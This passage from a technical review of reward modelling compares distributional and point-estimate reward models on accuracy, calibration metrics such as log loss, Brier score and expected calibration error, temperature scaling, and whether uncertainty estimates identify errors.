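A point-estimate model with one linear layer per attribute and the same weighting network could therefore produce identical scores. Quantile training can help only by finding better values of w̄ and b̄. Dorka suspects that quantile training handles conflicting annotations better, which is plausible because the quantile loss is less sensitive to extreme ratings than squared error is. But Dorka also used a penalty that shrinks the weights, which a point-estimate model could use too.

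QRM's lead over FsfairX is much larger (7.6 points), but this comparison is less informative. Dorka lists a total of 83.6 for FsfairX, but its four category scores average 84.7, so QRM's lead on those categories is 6.5 points. QRM's weighting network was also trained on 80,000 pairs from the same collection as *RewardBench*'s math items, which may explain part of the rise in the Reasoning score from 86.4 to 98.0. ArmoRM used the same pairs, so its comparison with QRM doesn't have this problem.

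The ordinal model has a better-controlled test. The headline results in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* compare it with public models that have other backbones and training data, but the paper also reports a separate experiment that trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with the Bradley-Terry loss. Accuracy with that loss was 1.1 to 2.1 points lower on every benchmark. One of the benchmarks, PPE, has human votes on about 16,000 pairs, so a gap of this size there is unlikely to come from the choice of test items. It could still come partly from chance differences between two training runs.

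Other choices mattered more than the loss function. Scoring by the most likely rating instead of the mean rating lowered accuracy by 8.7 to 17.5 points, mainly because of ties. Moving from the 7-billion-parameter backbone to the 32-billion one raised the average on three benchmarks from 64.6 to 68.5, but the 72-billion one averaged 67.6.

The ordinal model's advantage also depends on the strength of the baseline. In a role-play test of 7-billion-parameter models trained on role-play and general data, the ordinal model averaged 68.1 over four measures, compared with 66.3 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. A Bradley-Terry model with a margin term in its loss averaged 67.9 and had higher pairwise accuracy than the ordinal model (75.3 versus 74.4). The final version of the ordinal model, which also learns from labels of good, normal and bad quality, averaged 70.2.

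### Context labels in PRISM

Zhou and colleagues compare PRISM with a single Bradley-Terry head and with MiCRo, a mixture of point-estimate heads. All three use the same frozen backbone and learn from which response was preferred, but PRISM and MiCRo also learn from context labels, which indicate the criterion behind a preference.

| Test set | Single head | MiCRo | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 76.3 | 78.3 | 79.1 |
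| RPR | 65.9 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
| RewardBench | 89.9 | 90.2 | 91.8 |
| RM-Bench | 68.6 | 70.8 | 72.9 |

RPR contains pairs whose label reverses when the context changes. No model can predict these labels without knowing the context, whether it outputs a point estimate or a distribution, and the single head got only 33% of the scientific rigor pairs right. MiCRo does not predict variances, but it scores 16.2 points higher than the single head, which is most of PRISM's 17.3-point lead.

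On *RewardBench*, by contrast, MiCRo barely improves on the single head. PRISM's lead comes mostly from Chat Hard, where it scores 82.7 and the single head 73.5, a difference of 42 pairs out of 456. This is too large to be sampling error, since the item-by-item standard error would be only 3.1 points, a third of the difference, even if the two models never failed on the same pair. The gain is probably real for these trained models, but MiCRo also differs from PRISM in its training procedure, so the comparison doesn't show that the variances produced the gain.

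PRISM's 91.8 is also not comparable with the scores of QRM and URM, because Zhou and colleagues' averages match a weighting of the four categories by number of pairs, while Dorka (QRM) and Lou and colleagues (URM) weight them equally. With equal weights, PRISM scores 91.0, slightly below QRM's 91.2, and its lead over the single head grows from 1.9 to 2.6 points.

### Diffusion against ArmoRM

Wang and colleagues trained their diffusion model on ArmoRM's data with ArmoRM's backbone and attribute the improvement to the new output head. They also say that QRM, which averages 64.1, has the same backbone, but the QRM model in their table uses Llama 3.1 instead of Llama 3.

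| Benchmark | FsfairX | ArmoRM | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 62.9 | 66.5 | 65.6 |
| PPE, human votes | 63.1 | 60.6 | 62.5 |
| PPE, correctness | 61.1 | 61.4 | 63.8 |
| RMB, pairs | 70.2 | 64.6 | 78.0 |
| RM-Bench | 71.7 | 67.7 | 68.8 |
| JudgeBench | 56.6 | 53.2 | 58.6 |
| Average | 64.3 | 62.3 | 66.2 |

More than half of the diffusion model's 3.9-point lead over ArmoRM comes from RMB, where the two models' scores may not measure the same thing. The comparison uses 64.6 for ArmoRM, but *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports that figure as ArmoRM's score on all of RMB, including the harder best-of-N items. Wang and colleagues report 56.7 for ArmoRM on those items. If 64.6 is the average of the two parts, ArmoRM's accuracy on pairs is about 72.5. The diffusion model's lead would then be 5.5 points instead of 13.4 on RMB pairs, and about 2.6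 instead of 3.9 in the overall average.

FsfairX is the stronger point-estimate baseline, although it was trained on different data. Without RMB, it averages 63.1 and the diffusion model averages 63.9. The diffusion model scores clearly below FsfairX on RM-Bench and slightly below it on PPE's human votes. It also scores below ArmoRM on RewardBench 2, which Wang and colleagues used to tune the diffusion model's settings.

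The diffusion model's overall average across ten evaluations with different sampling seeds was 65.9, with a standard deviation of 0.2, so random sampling doesn't explain its lead over ArmoRM. All ten evaluations used the same trained model, so they don't measure how much retraining would change the result.

### Reading the RewardBench 2 table

Malik and colleagues list several distributional models alongside point-estimate models from the same families. The distributional model QRM-Gemma-2-27B scores 76.7, and the point-estimate model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scores 75.8. Similarly, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B scores 73.9 and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scores 73.1. The distributional model scores higher in both pairs, but this may not mean that predicting distributions improves accuracy.

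Lou and colleagues initialised URM with the Skywork model's weights and then trained it on HelpSteer2 ratings, so the 0.8-point gap between the two models includes the effect of extra training. It is unclear whether QRM-Gemma also started from the model it is compared with. Their names show only that both derive from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Dorka's paper describes a Llama 3 model, and Malik and colleagues' table does not list starting weights.

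Each of these scores has a standard error of 1.1 to 1.2 points. If the scores came from separate samples, the difference between two of them would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, twice the gap between URM and Skywork. The table doesn't contain the results needed for an item-by-item comparison.

Converting the domain scores into item counts shows that URM gets about 4 more items right than its Skywork backbone in Precise Instruction Following, 2 more in Math and 7 more in Focus, but 5 fewer in Factuality and 7 fewer in Safety. Excluding Ties, the net gain is one item out of 1,763. URM's average is higher mainly because it gained in small domains, which count as much as large ones.

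QRM-Gemma's advantage is larger by this count, at about 35 items, 23 of them in Factuality. But it doesn't keep that lead on PPE's human votes. Wang and colleagues report 52.3% for QRM-Gemma, barely above chance, while *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* lists 56.6% for the Skywork model. The figures come from different evaluations, so part of the gap may be due to how each team ran the models.

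Point-estimate models from the same developer vary by similar amounts. Skywork released a second version of each model, and on *RewardBench 2* the second Gemma version scores 0.5 points lower than the first, while the second Llama version scores 1.3 points lower. Other distributional models score lower than related point-estimate models. LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which Wang and colleagues also class as distributional, scores 72.5, which is 3.3 points below the first Skywork Gemma model. A QRM version based on Llama 3.1 scores 70.7, below both Skywork Llama models.

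### What else can raise accuracy

QRM, URM, PRISM and the diffusion model all start from a backbone that is already a reward model, and that backbone supplies most of their accuracy. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the distributional loss would work on a general language model, where the loss would have to shape the features itself. Only the ordinal model starts from a general language model.

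More detailed annotations can also help. A distributional model that sees the individual votes has more information than a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels, but a point-estimate model could use the same votes as soft labels. Dorka suggests training on individual annotations as a next step. The effect of annotations can be large. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the same diffusion head scored 54.6 on *RewardBench 2* when trained on 240,000 samples rated on 5 attributes, and 63.9 when trained on 284,000 samples rated on 19 attributes.

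Distributional heads also often have more parameters than point-estimate heads. The diffusion head has about 12 million, while a linear layer that maps FsfairX's 4,096 features to 19 attributes has about 78,000. A larger point-estimate head might capture some of the same patterns.

Averaging several trained models can raise accuracy even if nobody uses the spread of their predictions. Suppose the true margin on every pair is 1, and a model's predicted margin contains two independent normal errors, each with standard deviation 1. All models share one error, and the other is specific to each training run. A single model ranks the pair correctly with probability Φ(1/√2), or 76%. Averaging four models reduces the variance of the run-specific error from 1 to 0.25, which raises the probability to Φ(1/√1.25), or 81%. A distributional ensemble should therefore be compared with an ensemble of point-estimate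 models.

Averaging 32 samples from one diffusion model is different, because it mostly removes sampling noise, which a point-estimate model doesn't have.

### A fair protocol for accuracy

A comparison that isolates the effect of the output distribution would follow six rules.

1. **Same backbone.** Both models start from the same weights, and either both backbones stay frozen or both are trainable. Starting from an ordinary language model as well would show whether a gain depends on earlier reward-model training.
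2. **Same annotations.** If the distributional model sees individual ratings or context labels, the point-estimate model gets them too, through soft labels, squared error on the ratings or extra input.
3. **Equal cost.** The baseline may use as much computation as the distributional model. Wang and colleagues measured 64 milliseconds to score a response with the diffusion model and 39 with FsfairX. The extra 25 milliseconds would pay for many small point-estimate heads on the same backbone, whose scores one could average.
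4. **A fixed reduction.** The developers choose the rule and its settings before they see any test scores.
5. **Several training runs.** If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 0.7. With three runs of each model it falls to 0.4.
6. **Item-by-item comparison.** The developers publish each model's result on every item, so that others can calculate the error of the difference directly.

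URM-Det is another control, identical to URM except that it removes the spread. Comparing the two tests whether learning a distribution improves the scores even when the benchmark doesn't use it.

The next table applies the first five rules to the published comparisons. None of these comparisons reports an item-by-item test. For URM-MLE and the ordinal model, predicting a distribution takes almost no extra compute, so a single point-estimate model is a fair baseline.

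| Comparison | Same backbone | Same annotations | Equal cost | Reduction fixed in advance | Variation between training runs given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRM and ArmoRM | Yes | Nearly | Roughly | Yes, the mean | No |
| URM-MLE and URM-Det | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Ordinal model and Bradley-Terry loss | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |
| PRISM and a single head | Yes | No | Roughly | Unclear | No |
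| PRISM and MiCRo | Yes | Yes | Roughly | Unclear | No |
| Diffusion model and ArmoRM | Yes | Yes | No | No, tuned on RewardBench 2 | No, only between samplings |

The two comparisons that fully meet the first three rules have opposite results. The ordinal loss scored 1.1 to 2.1 points higher than Bradley-Terry training, while maximum-likelihood training of URM scored 0.3 to 0.7 points lower than URM-Det. The comparisons differ in backbone, data and type of distribution, so their results don't contradict each other. Repeating the ordinal experiment with several training runs would be an easy way to find out whether its gain is reliable.

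## Scoring predicted preference probabilities

Accuracy measures only whether a model predicts which response most people prefer. Measuring how well it predicts the share of people who prefer each response requires scoring its predicted probabilities. Point-estimate models can be scored this way too, because the Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference between two responses' rewards into a probability.

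### Four metrics for two kinds of label

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) sorts the usual metrics by the type of label and the type of prediction. A hard prediction names only the winner, while a soft one gives a probability.

| | Hard prediction | Soft prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Hard label | Accuracy | Log loss (cross-entropy) |
| Soft label | Regret | Brier score |

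Let p be the share of annotators who prefer response A, and q the model's predicted probability that a person prefers A.

- **Log loss** is −log q if the label names A and −log(1 − q) if it names B. Bradley-Terry training minimises this same quantity.
- **Regret** is the share of annotators who disagree with the model's pick, minus the share who would disagree with the best possible pick. If 70% prefer A, picking A has a regret of 0.30 − 0.30 = 0, and picking B has a regret of 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40.
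- The **Brier score** is the squared error of the probability, (q − p)². Many authors use it with hard labels instead, where it is (q − 1)² if the label names A and q² if it names B.

Lower is better for all three metrics. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer A, each label is one annotator's vote, and one model predicts 0.70 and another predicts 0.99.

| Forecast | Accuracy | Regret | Log loss | Brier score, single votes | Brier score, true share |
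|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 70% | 0 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 70% | 0 | 1.39 | 0.29 | 0.08 |

Both models pick A, so their accuracy and regret are equal. Log loss is 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 1.20 = 0.61 for the first model and 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 4.61 = 1.39 for the second. An uninformative model that predicted 0.50 would get a log loss of 0.69 and a Brier score of 0.25 on single votes, so the overconfident model scores worse than this baseline on this pair.

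### Why the true probability scores best

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. For the Brier score on single votes, the expected value is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the squared term is zero only when q = p. For log loss, the expected value is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), and its derivative with respect to q is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)). This is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the minimum is again at q = p.

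Absolute error on single votes lacks this property. Its expected value is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, which in the example is 0.42 for the forecast of 0.70 and 0.30 for the forecast of 0.99, so the exaggerated forecast scores better.

Of the two proper rules, log loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. If the losing response had a predicted probability of 0.99, the log loss is 4.6 and the Brier score is 0.98. At 0.9999, the log loss doubles to 9.2, while the Brier score barely changes. A few such pairs can dominate the average log loss. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore limits probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999 when training with the logarithmic rule, which caps the loss at 6.9.

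Any randomness in the reported probability provably makes the expected score worse. Under the Brier score, it worsens by exactly the variance of the report. This matters for distributional models that output samples. If a model estimates a true preference probability of 0.70 from one pair of sampled rewards, it reports either 0 or 1, and its expected Brier score is 0.42, compared with 0.21 for reporting 0.70 exactly. With 32 independent pairs, the expected score is 0.217.

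### Expected calibration error

A model is calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of 0.7 happen 70% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) estimates how far a model is from this. One sorts the predictions into bins, often ten of equal width, and compares the average prediction in each bin with the share of those predictions that came true:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |observed share in bin b − average prediction in bin b|,

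where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total. Suppose 100 predictions average 0.85 and 75% of them come true, while another 300 average 0.55 and 57% come true. The ECE is 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.04.

Errors within a bin can cancel. If a model predicts 0.61 for pairs with a true share of 0.69, and 0.69 for equally many pairs with a true share of 0.61, it ranks the two groups in the wrong order, but a bin from 0.6 to 0.7 shows no error. Narrower bins would reveal the mistake, but each holds fewer predictions, so its estimate is noisier.

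Sampling noise raises ECE because the absolute value counts chance deviations in either direction as error. With 100 independent pairs in a bin at 0.70, a perfectly calibrated model has an average gap of 3.7 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for 1,000 pairs. ECEs from test sets of different sizes are therefore not directly comparable.

### Counting each pair in both orders

Preference datasets usually list the chosen response first. If the forecast is the probability that the first response wins, the correct label is always "yes", and the ECE is meaningless.

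Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.70 to the response it scores higher in each of ten pairs, and that response is the chosen one in seven of them. The model is calibrated. But if the chosen response is always listed first, seven forecasts are 0.70, three are 0.30, and all ten come true, so the ECE is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Adding each pair in reverse order, with the opposite label, gives ten forecasts of 0.70, of which seven come true, and ten of 0.30, of which three come true. The ECE is then zero, the correct value for a calibrated model.

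*RewardUQ* computes its calibration metrics, including a version of ECE for interval bounds, on such a doubled test set. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) study reward models for simulated robots and always store the preferred behaviour second, so their calibration plots cover only half of the probability range. An equivalent alternative to doubling the test set is to record only the probability of the option the model rates as more likely to be preferred, which is always at least 0.5, and check how often that option is actually preferred.

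For a reward model that scores each response separately, the probabilities in the two orders always add up to 1. A judge that reads both responses together may be inconsistent. Li and colleagues prompted a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for the probability that one response was better, then swapped the responses. The model preferred the same response in both orders for only 50% of pairs, and the sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by 0.35 on average. Such judges need to be run in both orders, because subtracting the first probability from 1 would hide the inconsistency.

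Counting each pair in both orders makes exactly half of the labels positive. A model that always predicts 0.5 then has an ECE of zero, although its predictions are useless for choosing a response. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), a study of models that score the steps of a solution, likewise objects to binned metrics in general because a model can reach zero by always predicting the dataset average.

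The Brier score does not have this weakness. If the predictions within each bin are identical, the score on the doubled test set equals

0.25 + calibration error − resolution,

where the calibration error is the average squared gap between prediction and observed share, and resolution is the average squared distance of the observed shares from 0.5. The constant forecaster has no calibration error and no resolution, and scores 0.25. The forecaster who correctly says 0.70 has a resolution of 0.04 and scores 0.21. Saying 0.99 instead leaves the resolution at 0.04 but adds a calibration error of 0.084, for a total of 0.29.

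ECE is therefore useful for diagnosing why a model has a poor log loss or Brier score. It shouldn't decide which model is better.

### When the right answer is certain

Suppose 70% of people prefer a correct solution to a wrong one that is better presented. A model that has perfectly learned human preferences predicts 0.70 for the correct solution. A benchmark with verified answers always labels the correct solution as the winner, so on such pairs this model has an ECE of 0.30 and a log loss of 0.36. A model that always predicts 0.99 for the correct solution has an ECE and a log loss of about 0.01, so it scores better on this benchmark, even though it scores worse on human votes.

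The first model looks underconfident only because it estimates how many people will prefer a response, while the benchmark's labels record whether the response is correct. The vote share would match the probability of correctness if vote shares were calibrated, which *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) defines as answers with 60% of the votes being correct 60% of the time. Vote shares need not meet this condition. For example, if the correct solution gets 70% of the votes on every pair, answers with 70% of the votes are correct 100% of the time.

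Majority labels cause a milder version of the conflict. If 70% of people prefer A, the majority of three randomly chosen voters prefers A with probability 0.78, and the majority of five does with probability 0.84. So a model that correctly predicts 0.70 for one person's vote is underconfident about the majority label. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) finds the same trade-off in classification, where calibrating a model to voted labels makes it overstate the probability of the majority class.

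Anyone who reports a calibration result should state whether the labels are single votes, majority votes or verified answers. A distributional model designed to represent disagreement can be tested fairly only on single votes or vote shares.

### Calibration on RewardBench 2

In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) measured the calibration of the Bradley-Terry models on the *RewardBench 2* leaderboard. They left out the Ties domain and converted the four scores for each prompt into each response's probability of being the best. They then pooled the predictions for all four positions and calculated the ECE with ten bins.

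The standard way to convert rewards to probabilities is the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two responses. It divides the exponential of each response's reward by the sum of the exponentials for all four responses. The formula in the paper's appendix instead divides each reward by the sum of the rewards. Scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 would then give 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, which are not valid probabilities. If the code follows the printed formula, the results are unreliable for any model with negative scores.

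Thies and colleagues found that better-calibrated models also tend to be more accurate, though the two rankings differ. One would expect this on a benchmark with nearly certain labels, because if most models are very confident, those that make more mistakes have a larger gap between confidence and accuracy.

The correlation was strongest for the Focus and Safety domains and weakest for Math and Precise Instruction Following. Thies and colleagues suggest that quality varies more gradually in the first two, so confidence tracks it better. Domain size is a simpler explanation. Focus and Safety supply 54% of the items in the pooled ECE, while Math and Precise Instruction Following supply only 19%, so the ECE mostly reflects behaviour on the larger domains. Accuracy on the smaller domains is also noisier, which weakens any correlation with it.

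Pooling the four positions also makes overconfidence look smaller. Suppose a model always assigns 0.97 to its top response and 0.01 to each of the other three, and the top response is correct 80% of the time. The model is overconfident about the top response by 17 points. But three quarters of the pooled predictions are for the other responses, which are each correct 6.7% of the time, a gap of 5.7 points. The ECE is therefore 0.25 × 17 + 0.75 × 5.7, or about 8.5 points, half the error for the top response.

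The experiment excludes both of Dorka's quantile models because their outputs are not Plackett-Luce strengths. They are two of the distributional models on the leaderboard, and they might have an advantage in a test of probabilities. One could include them by computing each response's chance of being best from the predicted quantiles, or by fitting a scale to their mean scores.

A model can also be calibrated for pairs but not for the choice of the best response. In one of the paper's constructed examples, all six orders of three items are equally likely, but a model gives two opposite orders a probability of 1/3 each and the other four 1/12 each. It correctly predicts 50% for every pair, but it gives the item in the middle of the two opposite orders a 1/6 chance of coming first, when the true chance is 1/3.

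### The fair baseline: a fitted temperature

The scale of a point-estimate model's scores depends on training details, such as how long the model was trained. A model may rank responses well but have score margins that are consistently too large. Comparing its raw probabilities with those of a distributional model would then mostly measure this error in scale, which can be corrected by dividing all the scores by a single constant.

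Temperature scaling divides every margin by a constant T before applying the logistic function:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( (r(A) − r(B)) / T ).

One chooses T to minimise log loss on pairs outside the test set. A T above 1 moves all probabilities towards 0.5, and a T below 1 moves them away from it. The ranking stays the same, so accuracy does too (*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, 2026). In the first example, a forecast of 0.99 corresponds to a margin of 4.6. Setting T = 5.4 reduces the margin to 0.85 and the forecast to 0.70, which removes the difference between the two models.

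*From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) fits a separate temperature for each scoring model on 11,026 pairs, then calculates log loss and Brier score on 11,535 pairs with different prompts. The pairs used for fitting need the same kind of label as the test pairs, since a temperature that suits human votes would be too high for verified answers. Distributional models should also get a temperature, so that their scale is corrected just as it is for point-estimate models.

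Applying a temperature to a single reward does not give the probability that the response is correct. A system that blocks answers below a confidence threshold therefore needs a further calibration step (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, 2026).

Temperature scaling cannot change which pairs have the smallest margins. Suppose a point-estimate model gives a margin of 1 to two equally common kinds of pair, one with a 90–10 split among annotators and the other with a 60–40 split. The best temperature gives a probability of 0.75 for both kinds, with a log loss of 0.56. A model that predicts 0.90 and 0.60 has a log loss of 0.50, though both models have an accuracy of 75%. If a distributional model reduced log loss in this way, that would be evidence that it had learned something about disagreement.

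A point-estimate model could make the same predictions by giving the first kind of pair a margin of 2.2 and the second a margin of 0.4, so this result would not prove that the model needed a distribution. With only two responses per prompt, a margin can express any probability. With three, the margins constrain each other. If people prefer A to B and B to C 60% of the time each, a Bradley-Terry model has to predict that 69% prefer A to C. But B might be a risky joke that divides people, while A is a slightly better version of C. A Gaussian model that gives B a standard deviation of 1 and the others 0.1 can match both 60% figures and predict that over 99% prefer A to C. Testing this advantage requires votes on all three pairs.

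Published calibration results often lack the temperature baseline. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports an ECE on *RewardBench* of 26.7% for a Qwen2.5 baseline, 10.6% for its ordinal model and 5.2% for the final version, which also learns from quality labels. It calculates ECE by grouping ratings into bad, normal and good. Accuracy rose across these models from 70% to 81% to 91%. The comparison includes no rescaled Bradley-Terry model, so it is unclear how much of the calibration improvement comes from predicting a distribution.

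### Judges trained to report probabilities

Li and colleagues did include the baseline. They trained two language-model judges, based on Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion), to output the probability that response B is better than response A. One version was trained by imitation on 5,000 prompts with ten votes each, and another by reinforcement learning on 50,000 prompts with one vote each, with a reward based on the Brier score.

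Gemini 2.5 Flash cast the votes while playing randomly chosen characters, such as a safety advocate or a champion of concision. The "everyday user" character had four times the weight of each of the six others. The test set has 1,000 prompts with ten votes each. In the table, "raw" means the probabilities the untrained judge assigns to the words "A" and "B".

| Judge | Squared error against vote shares | ECE | Brier score | Agreement with majority |
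|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, raw | 0.116 | 0.129 | 0.142 | 81% |
| Gemma, temperature | 0.084 | 0.083 | 0.122 | 81% |
| Gemma, imitation | 0.097 | 0.097 | 0.126 | 83% |
| Gemma, reinforcement | 0.076 | 0.088 | 0.095 | 87% |
| Qwen, raw | 0.178 | 0.210 | 0.213 | 74% |
| Qwen, temperature | 0.117 | 0.153 | 0.165 | 74% |
| Qwen, imitation | 0.114 | 0.134 | 0.139 | 83% |
| Qwen, reinforcement | 0.089 | 0.102 | 0.110 | 86% |

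Fitting a single temperature achieved 81% of reinforcement learning's reduction in squared error for Gemma and 68% for Qwen. For Gemma, it also beat imitation on all three probability metrics and had the lowest ECE in the table. The trained judges are still better at least partly because they pick the majority's favourite more often, and fitting a temperature cannot improve how often a judge does that.

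The squared error column is the most relevant to disagreement. Li and colleagues calculated ECE and Brier score against the majority label and excluded ties, so a judge that matched the vote shares perfectly would look underconfident on both.

These results show that a judge can learn the splits in a simulated population, but they are weaker evidence about people. On PandaLM, a test set with three human annotators per item, Li and colleagues report only how often the judges match the majority (about 73% for both reinforcement-trained versions), which doesn't test the predicted probabilities.

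### Soft labels from three to five annotators

The best-known datasets with individual votes have only three to five annotators per pair, so their soft labels are rough estimates. If a true share p of annotators prefers one response, the share observed in n independent votes has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a true share of 70%, the standard deviation is 26 percentage points with three annotators, 20 with five and 14 with ten. Three annotators agree unanimously on such a pair 37% of the time, and five do so 17% of the time. Many pairs that appear clear are therefore contentious pairs with too few votes.

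Noisy labels still allow a fair comparison between models. Halpern and colleagues prove that the expected squared error against observed shares equals the true squared error plus a constant, the average of p(1 − p)/n, which is the same for every model. With a true share p of 70% and n = 4 annotators, the constant is 0.0525. On average, a perfect forecast of 0.70 then scores 0.0525 and a forecast of 0.80 scores 0.0625. Both scores exceed the true error by 0.0525, so the difference of 0.01 between them is correct.

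One can also estimate the constant and subtract it. If s is the observed share of n votes, s(1 − s)/(n − 1) is an unbiased estimate whenever n is at least 2. For three votes out of four, the estimate is 0.0625. In the test by Li and colleagues, each prompt had ten votes, so the constant cannot exceed 0.025. At least two thirds of the best judge's squared error of 0.076 therefore comes from its predictions rather than from sampling noise in the votes.

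Regret behaves similarly. On a pair with a true 50–50 split, neither choice causes regret, but with three votes the measured regret averages 0.25 whichever response the model picks. Log loss needs no correction. It is linear in the share, so its expected value is the same whether the share comes from one vote or many.

One vote on each of 4,000 pairs is usually better for comparing average scores than four votes on each of 1,000, because using more pairs reduces the error from the choice of prompts. Li and colleagues found a similar result in training, where a judge trained with reinforcement learning on 5,000 prompts with ten votes each did worse than one trained on 50,000 single votes.

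Identifying which pairs divide people requires more votes per pair. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) found that in classification tasks, a few annotators per item were enough for models to match the overall distribution of labels, but ranking items by how uncertain people were about them required many. Smoothing all predictions by the same amount could match the distribution but not produce the ranking, and a fitted temperature has the same limit.

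## Whether uncertainty estimates identify errors

A reward model's uncertainty estimates should be higher for the pairs it gets wrong. Developers could then accept its confident predictions and send the uncertain ones to a person or a slower, more accurate judge.

A well-calibrated model's uncertainty estimates may not identify its errors. Suppose a model ranks 75% of pairs correctly and assigns a probability of 0.75 to the response it ranks higher in every pair. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but its uncertainty is the same for every pair, so it cannot be used to tell which quarter of the predictions is wrong.

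### An early negative result

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, found such a gap in practice. They trained ensembles of reward models on people's comparisons of summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. Every member used the same pretrained language model, but each started with a different random output layer and trained on a different random half of the data. The predicted probabilities were well calibrated.

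Gleave and Irving tested whether the variance between ensemble members predicts error. A single vote doesn't show how far a predicted probability is from the true one, so they trained one model on all the human data and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then drew new labels from those probabilities, trained ensembles on part of the data, and measured how far each ensemble's prediction was from the first model's probability. The variance had a rank correlation with this error of about 0.25 for small ensembles and at most 0.36 for an ensemble of 42. They estimated that the variance explained at most 13% of the variation in error.

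The variance also did not help in choosing which pairs to label. With a budget of 4,096 labels, labeling the pairs on which the members disagreed most gave no higher accuracy than labeling random pairs.

Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they came from one pretrained model. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) reported that shared pretraining limits the diversity of reward models. Gleave and Irving's 2022 result covers only summarisation and models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, but the correlation between uncertainty and error grew only modestly with model size.

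### Intervals and four outcomes

*RewardUQ* compares newer methods on a wider range of tasks, using the intervals described earlier (the reward r plus or minus β times the uncertainty u). A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses do not overlap, which means that

|r(A) − r(B)| > β (u(A) + u(B)).

Suppose A has a reward of 2.0, B has 1.0, and both have an uncertainty of 0.3. With β = 2, A's interval runs from 1.4 to 2.6 and B's from 0.4 to 1.6. They overlap, so the prediction is unconfident. With β = 0.5, A's interval runs from 1.85 to 2.15 and B's from 0.85 to 1.15. These don't overlap, so the same prediction is confident.

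The intervals also bound the probability that people prefer A. The upper bound compares the top of A's interval with the bottom of B's, and the lower bound compares the bottom of A's with the top of B's. With β = 2, the probability lies between σ(1.4 − 1.6) = 0.45 and σ(2.6 − 0.4) = 0.90. A prediction is confident exactly when this range excludes 0.5.

Adding the two responses' uncertainties can make a clear preference look doubtful. In the earlier Bayesian-head example, each response had an uncertainty of about 1, but the uncertainty of their difference was only 0.1. With β = 0.5, their margin would still have to exceed 1.0 to count as confident.

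Each prediction is either correct or wrong, and either confident or not. The table shows the four combinations for a hypothetical model that is correct on 90% of pairs, and is confident on half of its correct predictions and a tenth of its wrong ones.

| | Confident | Unconfident |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45% (confident true) | 45% (unconfident true) |
| Wrong | 1% (confident false) | 9% (unconfident false) |

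### The ranking score

To rank models, *RewardUQ* combines the cells into one number. If a is the accuracy, and CT and CF are the shares of all predictions that are confident true and confident false, the ranking score is

RS(α) = CT / (a + α(1 − a)) − CF / ((1 − a) + αa),

where α is a constant between 0 and 1.

At α = 0, the score is the share of correct predictions that are confident minus the share of wrong predictions that are confident, so accuracy does not directly affect it. For example, a model that is confident on 40 of 100 correct predictions and 2 of 10 wrong ones scores 0.2. A model that is confident on 42 of 105 correct predictions and 1 of 5 wrong ones also scores 0.2, although its accuracy is 95% rather than 91%.

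At α = 1 the score is CT − CF, so unconfident predictions do not affect it. A model with 40 confident true and 2 confident false predictions out of 110 scores 0.35 whether it is right on 60 or 8 of the other 68 pairs. *RewardUQ* uses α = 0.2 as a compromise.

One way to test the score is to apply it to a point-estimate model, whose intervals have zero width. All its predictions are confident unless two rewards are exactly equal. At α = 0.2, a point-estimate model with 90% accuracy scores 0.9/0.92 − 0.1/0.28 = 0.62. The imaginary model from the table, which has the same accuracy, scores 0.45/0.92 − 0.01/0.28 = 0.45.

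| Model, both 90% accurate | α = 0 | α = 0.2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width intervals | 0 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Confident on half of correct and a tenth of wrong predictions | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

The order reverses at α = 1/11 (about 0.09). At the value *RewardUQ* uses, a model that gives no information about its uncertainty ranks above one that flags 90% of its errors.

The reason is an implicit price for caution. For a model of fixed accuracy, marking another group of predictions as unconfident raises the score only if the share of wrong predictions in that group is above

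((1 − a) + αa) / (1 + α).

At 90% accuracy, this threshold is 10% for α = 0, 23% for α = 0.2 and 50% for α = 1. The cautious model marks 54% of its predictions as unconfident, and 17% of those are wrong. This is well above the overall error rate of 10%, so the flags are informative, but it is below the 23% threshold for α = 0.2.

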